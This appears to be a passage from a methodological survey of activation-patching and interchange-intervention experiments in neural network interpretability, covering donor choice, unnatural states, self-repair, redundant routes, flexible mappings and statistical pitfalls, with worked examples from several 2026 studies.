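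If a route carries a representation of either a cello or a trumpet, the average is halfway between the two and may not correspond to any instrument. Averaging vectors of equal length that point in different directions also produces a shorter vector. For example, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of about 0.71 instead of 1. An experimenter can rescale the average to the usual length. Otherwise, the shorter length could itself affect the result, as an extreme gate weight can when an experimenter forces a choice of expert.

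A shuffled replacement avoids both problems because the model produced it, though for a different input. A matched replacement is more precise if the two inputs differ in only one relevant way. It is easy to introduce a second difference by accident, as in the pair "nurse" and "man".

### A message and the channel that carries it

Shuffled content is especially useful when a model has learned to use an extra channel. If opening the channel improves performance, the model may be using the content of the messages, but it may also benefit from the extra computation or from receiving any familiar vector there.

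*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of diffusion language models, which write an answer by repeatedly revising a partly masked text instead of producing it from left to right. One copy of the model compressed its internal state into four vectors of 128 numbers and sent them to another copy, which kept its own prompt and draft. Gazzaev and colleagues trained only the small components that write and read the messages.

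The experiments compared the right message with no message (the presence effect) and with a message from another example (the content effect). In the first of three tasks, the receiver needed a fact from the sender to complete a chain of facts. In the second, one copy knew which of ten codes the question asked for and the other had the table of codes, so one had to send a request and the other had to reply. The third used 1,000 science questions with eight options, and each copy had one of the two facts needed for the answer.

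| Task and model | No message | Right message | Another example's message | Content effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of facts, Tiny-A2D | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% | 63.6 |
| Request and reply, Dream-7B | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0 |
| Science questions, Dream-7B | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% | 34.0 |

The 95% interval for the content effect is 61.5 to 65.8 points for the chains and 30.7 to 37.2 points for the science questions. On the chains, accuracy was near chance when the message consisted of zeros or random numbers, or was one the receiver had produced itself, so the channel alone did not help in that task.

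In the science questions, the presence effect was only 8.2 points (interval 5.7 to 10.7). The content effect is four times as large because it also includes the harm from a wrong message:

34.0 = (80.8 − 72.6) + (72.6 − 46.8) = 8.2 + 25.8

Three quarters of the content effect thus comes from the swapped message making the receiver perform worse than it would with no message. The effect is good evidence that the receiver uses the content, since a benefit from receiving any message at all would have remained after the swap. But the 34 points overstate the benefit of communication because they include the harm done by the wrong message.

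It is also unclear whether the science messages contain much more than a choice of one of the eight options. Gazzaev and colleagues trained the sender's component to preserve the label of the correct answer, and they always took the wrong message from a question with a different label. A message from another question with the same label would help test this. If it worked as well as the right message, the receiver would need only the sender's choice and not its evidence.

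A matched replacement gives more specific evidence in the first two tasks. When the experimenters changed one fact on the sender's side, the receiver in the chain task changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the answer that fitted the new fact in 72.9%. In the request-and-reply task, the receiver gave the new code every time.

All the content effects come from repeated exchanges. On the science questions, a single message just before the receiver's decision gave 87.8% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for four rounds, a difference of 7.0 points (interval 4.4 to 9.6). In the request-and-reply task, a single late message gave only 10.8%, because the other copy could no longer look up the code in time.

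### Language and content in translation

Comparing several donors at each layer can show when different kinds of information reach the same place. Qian and Scherrer (2026) did this in *Language Defaults Before Content* with Gemma 3, a 34-layer, 4-billion-parameter model from Google. They took sentences that the model translates well in one direction and badly in another, such as from Hindi into English and from Kashmiri into Chinese. Both prompts had the same content in different languages. They copied the last-token activation from the successful prompt into the failing prompt, one layer at a time.

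A successful copy could transfer the meaning of the sentence or just the choice of language. To separate these, Qian and Scherrer used four replacements:

- The matched donor came from the same sentence in the successful direction.
- The shuffled donor came from a different sentence in the successful direction.
- The average donor was the mean over all successful prompts, rescaled to the usual length.
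- The difference vector was the average successful activation minus the average failing one, which they added to the recipient's own activation instead of overwriting it.

If the donor transfers only a language, all four donors should work equally well. If it transfers the meaning of the sentence, the matched donor should do better than the other three.

In pairs whose successful direction was into English, all four replacements began to work at the same layer. The table shows how much closer the output came to the correct English translation, measured on a 100-point scale of character and word overlap.

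| Replacement | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched donor | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled donor | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Average donor | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Difference vector | 6.7 | 29.4 |

At layer 16, the donor activation made the model write in English, but which sentence it came from made no measurable difference. The difference between matched and shuffled donors was −0.02 points (*p* = 0.96). At layer 17, the matched donor produced a gain of 36.1 points, compared with 31.8 for the shuffled one.

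The effect of content is easier to see in pairs where both directions end in the same language, because the donor then can't change the output language. At layer 17, the matched donor improved the translation by 1.8 points, the average donor lowered it by 0.3, and the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.4. The right content therefore improves the translation by about 4.1 points compared with a wrong sentence, but by only 2.1 compared with the average. As with the science questions, about half of the larger difference arises because the wrong content makes the output worse.

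Qian and Scherrer also used multiple-choice reading questions that the model got right in one language and wrong in another. Between layers 16 and 17, accuracy with the matched donor rose from 22% to 71%. With the shuffled and average donors, it stayed at 26% and 24%, close to chance. Content transferred at the same layer as in their other task, which is reassuring because the tasks are so different.

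Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order. The output switched to English at layer 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama, and the effect of content appeared one layer later in both. The separation was less clear in Llama, where the effect of language grew gradually over several layers and the matched donor already had a 0.74-point advantage when the output switched to English. This was a small part of the total effect of 46.6 points, but it was statistically significant.

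The first stage seems to be a default towards English rather than a general choice of language. When the successful direction led to a language other than English, the switch mostly began at layers 22 to 24. It was rare between closely related languages such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, where at most 12% of outputs switched. The experiment also tracks only the last token. Before layer 17, the meaning of the sentence may be at the positions of the source text, so layer 17 is where the meaning becomes available at the last position, not necessarily where the model works it out.

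### Swapping parts of one picture

Donors can also come from elsewhere in the same input, which keeps the overall setting fixed. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Scaffolding*, built a model that can trigger the retrieval of visual details while it reasons. Each time, a small retrieval component selects regions of the picture and inserts their vectors into the model's reasoning text. The two tasks were counting objects in a crowded scene and tracing curves that cross each other.

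To test whether the model used these vectors, Shao and colleagues replaced them with the same number of vectors from other regions of the same picture, in the same places in the text. Replacing every inserted vector lowered accuracy from 55.5% to 2.4% on counting and from 59.4% to 2.8% on tracing. The table shows the results of replacing the vectors at one request in the middle of the reasoning.

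| Replacement at one request | Tracing (points) | Counting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All vectors | −41.7 | −22.6 |
| All vectors, second random choice | −38.5 | −20.2 |
| All vectors, third random choice | −42.7 | −32.1 |
| All vectors, original lengths kept | −41.7 | −22.6 |
| Half the vectors | −7.3 | +2.4 |

Giving the replacement vectors the original lengths did not change the loss, so unusually long or short vectors can't explain it. Results were also fairly consistent across the different random choices. Replacing half the vectors at one request did little harm (both intervals include zero), but replacing half at every request lowered accuracy on tracing by 50 points.

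These losses measure the harm from the wrong region, which can be far greater than the benefit of having a region at all. Shao and colleagues trained a second model on the same data without the inserted vectors, and it got 53.1% on tracing. The first model beat it by 19.4 points in its best setting with correct vectors, but was about 50 points worse with wrong vectors everywhere. On counting, the second model got only 7.4%, so the vectors are responsible for most of the first model's success there. Retraining without a route therefore adds a measure of how well the model could have learned to do the task without it.

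The inserted vectors also influenced which region the model selected next. The experimenters replaced the vectors at one request and forced the model's words to stay the same up to the next request. The next selection still changed in 71 of 96 tracing examples and 55 of 84 counting examples. The words were identical, so they can't have caused the change. But the donor regions were random, and no hypothesis predicted which region the model should select instead, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the vectors sensibly.

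### Agreement between methods

The choice of replacement matters less if several replacements lead to the same conclusion. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, checked whether they do for a model that controls a simulated robot arm using pictures from two cameras, measurements of the arm's position, and a written instruction. They divided each task into three to six phases and used Shapley averages to estimate how much each input in each phase contributed to success. After each replacement, they ran the simulation to the end, so an early mistake could change everything the cameras recorded later.

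Kim and Park replaced the camera pictures with an average picture, a plain grey one, a blurred version or random noise. Across 30 tasks, rankings of the inputs correlated at 0.73 to 0.82 between methods, where 1 means an identical order, and the three most important inputs overlapped by 86% to 93%. The sizes of the contributions depended on the method, so Kim and Park sensibly emphasise the rankings.

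The agreement between the rankings may look stronger than it is, because Kim and Park tried four different replacements only for the camera pictures. They always replaced the arm's position with an average and the instruction with an empty text, so part of each ranking is based on the same replacements.

The choice of replacement also affects comparisons between inputs. An empty instruction removes the goal, while an average arm position still gives the model a plausible position. If the instruction then appears more important than the position, this may be partly because its replacement was more extreme. A typical instruction for a different task would have been more comparable to the average position, though it could also have sent the arm to the wrong object.

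### States the model never produces

The most serious objection to any kind of replacement is that it can put a model in a state that never occurs on its own, so the result may reflect the intervention instead of the model. Someone could at least film a cello while a trumpet plays, but copying an activation from one run into another may create a state that no input would produce.

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, describe a case in which this produces a convincing but false result. It arises when an experimenter replaces only one direction within an activation. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for pictures of a cello and −1 for pictures of a trumpet, but no later component reads it. The second is 0 for every real input, but later components would respond to it strongly if it ever changed:

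output = 3 × second number

The second number is a dormant direction, because it could affect the output but never does. Now take a trumpet picture as the recipient, with activation (−1, 0), and a cello picture as the donor, with activation (1, 0). Copying the whole activation gives (1, 0), and the output stays at 0. Copying only the part along the diagonal *d* = (1, 1)/√2 gives

(−1, 0) + √2 · *d* = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

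and the output becomes 3. The first number supplies a difference between the pictures, and the diagonal turns this difference into a change in the second number. It looks as though *d* carries the identity of the instrument to the output, but the original model never uses either number for this purpose.

Freezing the attention weights helps when a partial swap redirects attention, but it would not help here, because the false effect doesn't pass through those weights. The danger is greatest when an experimenter searches for the direction that changes the answer most, since this search will favour the diagonal over a direction that carries the right information but has a weaker effect.

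An unnatural state isn't always a problem. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harmless departures from ones that open hidden paths. In the example, changing the first number to 5 would be very unnatural but harmless, because no later component reads it. Changing the second number from 0 to 1 is a smaller departure, but it changes the output. Distance from natural states is therefore a warning sign, but it isn't enough to determine whether a result is misleading.

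### Self-repair

An intervention can also underestimate a component's contribution. In self-repair, later components compensate for a change to an earlier one. Suppose component A adds 4 to the answer margin and component B adds 1, but B adds 4 when A is removed. Removing A lowers the margin from 5 to 4, so an experimenter would conclude that A contributes 1, although it supplied 4 of the 5 points in the normal run.

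Both numbers are useful. The model as a whole depends on A for only 1 point of the margin, because B compensates when A is removed. To measure what A contributes in the normal run, the experimenter can use path patching to remove A while holding B at its normal value, which lowers the margin by 4 points. But the model would not produce this combination of a missing A and an unchanged B on its own.

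Kale and colleagues found a related form of backup in Nemotron 3 Nano. Two of its attention layers, 33 and 42, can use the key (the name needed for the second step of a question) to look up an answer. The key's effect falls after layer 33 and then grows again, mostly at recurrent layer 37. When the researchers removed the key before layer 33, layer 42 still performed a lookup. Replacing the output of layer 37 as well removed 64% of that remaining lookup, while the same replacement at a comparison layer removed none. The heads in layer 42 also mattered more when the early key was weak. Intervening only before layer 33 would therefore underestimate how much the model relies on the key. Layer 37 also restores the key when the earlier layers are intact, so it may be a built-in second source of the key more than a reaction to damage.

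Something similar can happen outside the network. In the robot experiments, Kim and Park studied pairs of inputs from different phases where the later input seemed to make up for the earlier one. The later input raised the success rate by 2.5 percentage points when the earlier one was intact and by 8.2 when it was missing. Kim and Park had selected the pairs for this pattern, so a large ratio between the two gains is not surprising. Fresh runs on 38 of the strongest pairs give better evidence, and in these the gain from the later input was again larger when the earlier one was missing, by 6.6 points on average (interval 2.9 to 10.6).

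### Controls and measurements of drift

In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of two language models responsible for toxic responses, and tried to avoid unnatural states by not intervening. Instead of copying activations, they gave more weight to real runs whose activations resembled the ones another prompt would produce. After they also adjusted for the topic of conversation, responsibility appeared to be spread over more layers. However, a fixed model always produces the same activation for a given prompt, so the data contain no example of one prompt with another's activation. To create some overlap, they compressed the prompts and activations to 25 numbers each. The method is preliminary, and it gives up the main advantage of experimenting on networks, which is that researchers can run the missing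 combination directly.

Most researchers do run the combination and try to show that it is close enough to normal. One way is to take the donor from a matched real prompt. Kale and colleagues did this in all their transplants, and their memory experiment shows how much it helps. In Nemotron-H, installing a memory from a prompt with the same facts but a different question changed accuracy by −0.2 points (±0.5). Exchanging two people's locations in that memory lowered accuracy by a further 2.8 points (±1.5). Since installing a foreign memory did almost no damage, the additional loss must come from the exchanged facts.

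Swapping in a random donor tests whether any disturbance of the right size would have had the same effect as the original swap. A same-content donor is a second control for this, and swapping it in should preserve the behaviour, as in causal scrubbing.

Kale and colleagues used same-content donors to check which recurrent layers carry out a lookup after the last attention layer. They inserted a donor's state just past that layer, which produced a key effect of 0.418 logits. Holding the outputs of two later recurrent layers at their normal values reduced it to 0.111. They then supplied those two outputs from other donors:

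| Outputs of the two layers | Key effect, original stories | Key effect, new stories |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0.418 | 0.126 |
| Held at the recipient's normal values | 0.111 | 0.010 |
| From a donor with the same key and a different answer | 0.406 | 0.117 |
| From a donor with a different key and the same answer | −0.041 | −0.053 |

Both kinds of donor came from outside the run, but only those with the right key restored the effect, so general damage from a foreign state can't explain this pattern. The new stories, which used a different sentence template, showed the same pattern with a much weaker effect.

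This experiment is still clearly open to the objection about unnatural states, because the donor's state entered the network one layer later than where it came from. Kale and colleagues acknowledge that this is unnatural by construction. In an appendix, they measured how far the altered runs drifted by checking whether more of their final-layer states fell in the extreme tail of the natural range than in unaltered runs. In the hybrids, the share of extreme states stayed close to the share in unaltered runs. In the memory experiments, the difference was −0.01, give or take 0.01, for every swap. The plain transplant into the same layer was the only intervention for which the estimate was too uncertain to rule out some extra drift.

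The final layer is a convenient place to measure drift, but a measurement just after the intervention would be more likely to detect an unnatural state. By the final layer, the network has turned the inserted state into a prediction, and a run that went through a dormant direction may end in an ordinary state for the wrong answer. The earlier measurement could still miss an unnatural combination of ordinary values. If two numbers in an activation are always both 1 or both −1, the state (1, −1) looks normal to any test that examines one number at a time. Kale and colleagues accept that their measurements can't show that every inserted state is natural, and they also rely on the donor controls.

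## When several attributions fit the same result

Suppose a swap passes every check on its replacement. The donor is a real input, random donors have no effect, and the network's later states stay within their usual range. Replacing the cello's activation on one route with the trumpet's changes the answer from "cello" to "trumpet". The natural conclusion is that the model uses this route to identify the instrument, but that conclusion also assumes that:

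- the route carried the identity of the instrument, and not some other difference between the two inputs
- the effect is typical, and not just the largest of many that the experimenter measured
- no other route does the same job
- no rival account of the network predicts the same result.

Matched donors and tests in which each explanation predicts a different answer help with the assumption about content. Even when every swap is clean, the other assumptions can fail, and it can be wrong to infer from an unchanged answer that the network didn't use a route.

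### Two routes when either is enough

A model receives a picture and a recording, and the question is "Is there a cello?" Suppose the answer margin is 3 if either input contains a cello and −3 if neither does.

| | Cello recording | Trumpet recording |
|---|---|---|
| Cello picture | 3 | 3 |
| Trumpet picture | 3 | −3 |

Swapping only the picture or only the recording in the cello video leaves the margin unchanged, but swapping both lowers it by 6. An experimenter who made only the two single swaps would conclude that the model uses neither input. In the trumpet video, either swap alone raises the margin by 6. The four-cell test avoids the mistake because it gives each input a main effect of 3.

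Philosophers call this overdetermination, a well-known problem for theories that define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so by this definition neither rock caused it to break.

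*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that research on neural networks has inherited this problem by relying on the same idea of causation. The problem can arise even when neurons are only partly redundant. Suppose two neurons each send 0.9 to a later component, which adds its inputs and caps the total at 1. Removing one neuron lowers the total only from 1 to 0.9, while removing both lowers it to 0. A researcher who tests the neurons one at a time and keeps only those responsible for at least 20% of the effect would discard both.

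It is unclear how often this happens in large models. When Mueller wrote, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and he notes that causes in a network usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. There was already evidence of self-repair, which Mueller treats as a related problem called preemption, as when Suzy's rock breaks the bottle but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Removing components one at a time can then reveal the main component but will miss the backup.

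Joint swaps can reveal redundant routes, but there are too many combinations to try them all. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and about 10⁴³ possible sets. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time. He also recommends testing in both directions, by removing a component's contribution where it is present and adding it where it is absent. Removing only one of two perfectly redundant routes has no effect, so a greedy search that only removes components can miss both, whereas adding the cello to a trumpet video reveals both at once.

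### Effects that don't form a chain

One swap may show that the picture changes an activation, and another may show that the activation changes the answer. Together, they don't prove that the picture affects the answer through that activation. The activation might contain two numbers, with the picture changing only the first and the answer depending only on the second.

Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks, and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but it would be odd to say that the hiker survived because of the boulder. To support a claim about a whole route, an experimenter therefore has to test the whole route rather than each step separately, for instance with path patching.

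Keeping only the components that affect the final answer can cause the opposite mistake. An earlier study of Pythia-70M, a small language model, had found a feature that helps the model continue numbered lists, but nothing that explained where the feature came from. Mueller repeated the analysis with the feature's activation as the outcome and found earlier features that responded to particular numbers, then to sequences of numbers, and then to increasing sequences.

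### Routes that cancel

Now suppose three routes, A, B and C, affect the margin. Each has a value of 2 when it carries "cello" and −2 when it carries "trumpet", and the network adds A and B but subtracts C:

margin = A + B − C

| Routes that carry "cello" | Margin |
|---|---|
| All three | 2 |
| A only | 2 |
| B only | 2 |
| A and B | 6 |
| A and C | −2 |
| B and C | −2 |
| None | −2 |

Someone who thinks only A matters could test this by keeping "cello" on A and swapping the other two routes. The margin stays at 2, so the claim gets a perfect score. But the claim that only B matters gets a perfect score on the equivalent test, and the two claims contradict each other. Both are wrong, because swapping either A or B alone reverses the answer, and swapping C alone triples the margin.

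Experimenters need both single and joint swaps, because single swaps don't reveal two redundant routes and a joint swap doesn't reveal two routes that cancel each other.

An experimenter could also choose the donors for B and C independently. If each donor is equally likely to be a cello or a trumpet, and A keeps "cello", the possible margins are 2, 2, 6 and −2. The explanation now clearly fails in half the cases. But the average is still 2, so an experimenter who looked only at the average would miss the failure.

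### Several circuits for one function

Even a complete set of swaps may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute it, including these two:

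(*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*)

(*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*)

The formulas always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. A mechanistic explanation should identify which steps the network takes and where it takes them.

The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. They then interpreted the units in each circuit as logic gates and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

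They also worked in the other direction, choosing two algorithms and looking for groups of units that might hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They tested these groups with interchange interventions and counted a match only if every swap had the predicted result. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The circuit count is the less worrying of the two, because giving the right answers on its own is a weaker requirement for a circuit than passing a swap test. Some of the 159 matches may also reflect real redundancy. If two groups of units both compute "*a* or *b*", a match with either group is correct, but it would be wrong to claim that it is the only one. Redundancy can't explain why two different algorithms passed the same test, though.

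The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This gives some hope for models that have to do many things with the same components, but the networks tested were extremely small, and nobody can run the same exhaustive search on a language model.

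Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to change a model's answer could likewise use any explanation that predicts the effect of the change. Uniqueness matters more for the claim that the model uses one route rather than another, because explanations that predict the same result for every tested swap can still attribute it to different routes.

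Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle which attribution is correct. Méloux and colleagues found that they couldn't use simplicity to single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it uses one more unit than an entirely different one.

A further swap can sometimes help. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post about another toy network, divides the network into a proposed circuit and everything else. Several circuits passed the usual tests perfectly. Copying the circuit's activations into another run restored the original answer, and replacing them in the original run removed it. The author then swapped the rest of the network to check that it couldn't restore or disrupt the answer. One set of units scored highest on both of these additional tests. But the same units can be connected in different ways, and versions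 of the circuit with different connections tied for the best score, so the swaps identified the units but not the connections between them.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

In a large network, a variable such as "the instrument is a cello" rarely has a group of neurons to itself. Researchers therefore often translate an activation into new coordinates, swap some of those, and translate the result back. If *h* is the recipient's activation and *h*′ is the donor's, the swapped activation is

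φ⁻¹(some coordinates of φ(*h*′), the rest from φ(*h*))

Here φ is the translation, or mapping, and φ⁻¹ reverses it. Researchers commonly train φ so that swaps have the effects a proposed algorithm predicts, then report the interchange accuracy, which is the share of test swaps that have the predicted effects.

Causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated φ can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without a limit, and under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of any network that performs the task. The most important conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible answer, every layer has some activation that leads to it.

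After the swap, the new coordinates come partly from one input and partly from another, and this combination usually doesn't match any real input. An unrestricted inverse mapping φ⁻¹ can therefore send it to any activation, including one that makes the network give the predicted answer. In that case, the mapping has carried out the algorithm, and the network has only converted the result into an answer.

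Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences in which two people, say Juana and Kristi, find something and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, they got perfect interchange accuracy in Pythia models with random weights. Accuracy was also high, though not perfect, in trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task.

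The choice of mapping can also change which layers seem to contain a variable. In a small network trained to compare two pairs of inputs, a flexible mapping was nearly perfectly accurate in every layer. A linear mapping (here, essentially a rotation of the coordinates) worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. Taken alone, the linear result would normally suggest that the network no longer keeps the intermediate result there in a usable form.

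### Restricting and testing the mapping

One answer is to allow only simple mappings. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of a linear mapping roughly followed the model's progress during training, while a flexible mapping was nearly perfect from the start. The linear result therefore looks much more informative, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify that intuition. There is good evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which a linear mapping could miss. The interchange accuracy of linear mappings also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy on the task, so these mappings too may have learned part of the task.

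Testing the mapping on new material is a more direct check, but the new material needs to change something that a memorised mapping would depend on. Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping that did well on new sentences with familiar names but had low accuracy on names it had not been trained on. Another useful control is to apply the same training procedure to a network with random weights. If it works equally well there, the result is not evidence of what the real network learned.

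It also helps to write down, before the experiment, what each explanation predicts. This stops the experimenter from adjusting the mapping or the explanation to fit the result. It also shows whether any result could separate the explanations, as the "cod" test could separate a pointer from a finished answer. Stating predictions in advance can't rule out an explanation that nobody has thought of.

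### Averages over different items

Suppose swapping a route raises the margin by 2 on half the items and lowers it by 2 on the other half. The average effect is 0, as it would be if the route had no effect on any item. Similarly, an average of 1 could come from an effect of 1 on every item, or from an effect of 10 on a tenth of them and no effect on the rest.

Averaging the absolute effects prevents cancellation, but almost any swap changes the margin slightly, so the average will be above zero even for an irrelevant route. That average needs a comparison with swaps that shouldn't matter. If the hypothesis predicts the direction of the effect for each item, the average change in the predicted direction is a better measure, because real effects add up even when their signs differ, while irrelevant changes tend to cancel.

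### Shares of small totals

Shares have a further problem, because a small total can make them enormous. Here is an invented example with two items:

| | Effect through the route | Total effect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 10% |
| Item 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 300% |

The route's share averages 155% across items, but the route accounts for only 1.3 of the combined total of 10.1, or 13%. Nearly all of the difference comes from one item on which the full swap had almost no effect.

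Researchers sometimes clip shares, replacing values above 100% with 100% and negative values with 0. This lowers the average to 55%, which is still four times the share of the combined total. Clipping also hides the unusual result on the second item. Dividing the average effect by the average total is more stable, as long as the average total isn't close to zero. Reporting the effects themselves instead of shares avoids the problem.

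### The largest effect in a search

Researchers often try a swap at many layers and positions and report the largest effect. Suppose there are 100 locations, each of which carries 30% of an effect on average, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between prompts. If the locations vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the largest share on a typical prompt will be about 105%, or 100% after clipping. A reader could wrongly conclude that one location carries the whole effect, when each carries only 30% on average.

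Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, a paper mainly about AI consciousness, reports a statistic of this kind in an appendix on patching experiments with eight open-weight models. Khadangi made each model continue a prompt with each of its two most likely next tokens, then copied activations from one continuation into the other. The reported share of the effect was 1.000 in seven models and 0.985 in the eighth.

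According to the table's caption, these figures are averages of the largest clipped share found on each prompt. They are good evidence that the search nearly always found some location where a swap reproduced the whole effect. They don't show that it was the same location each time, or that a typical location had much effect.

A very high maximum may be unavoidable in this design. Khadangi gave both runs the same text after the forced token, so they differ only in that token. As with the word embeddings in GPT-2, copying the token's activation at the input to the first layer would always reproduce the full effect. If the search included that location, a score of 1 gives no information about how the model processes the token later.

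The usual solution is to choose the location on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another. Khadangi used 20 prompts for four of the models and 8 for the other four, so splitting them would leave few for each step. The paper recommends setting thresholds before looking at the results, and researchers could choose the layer and position in advance too. When a search is unavoidable, repeating it with irrelevant donors shows how large a maximum the search alone can produce.
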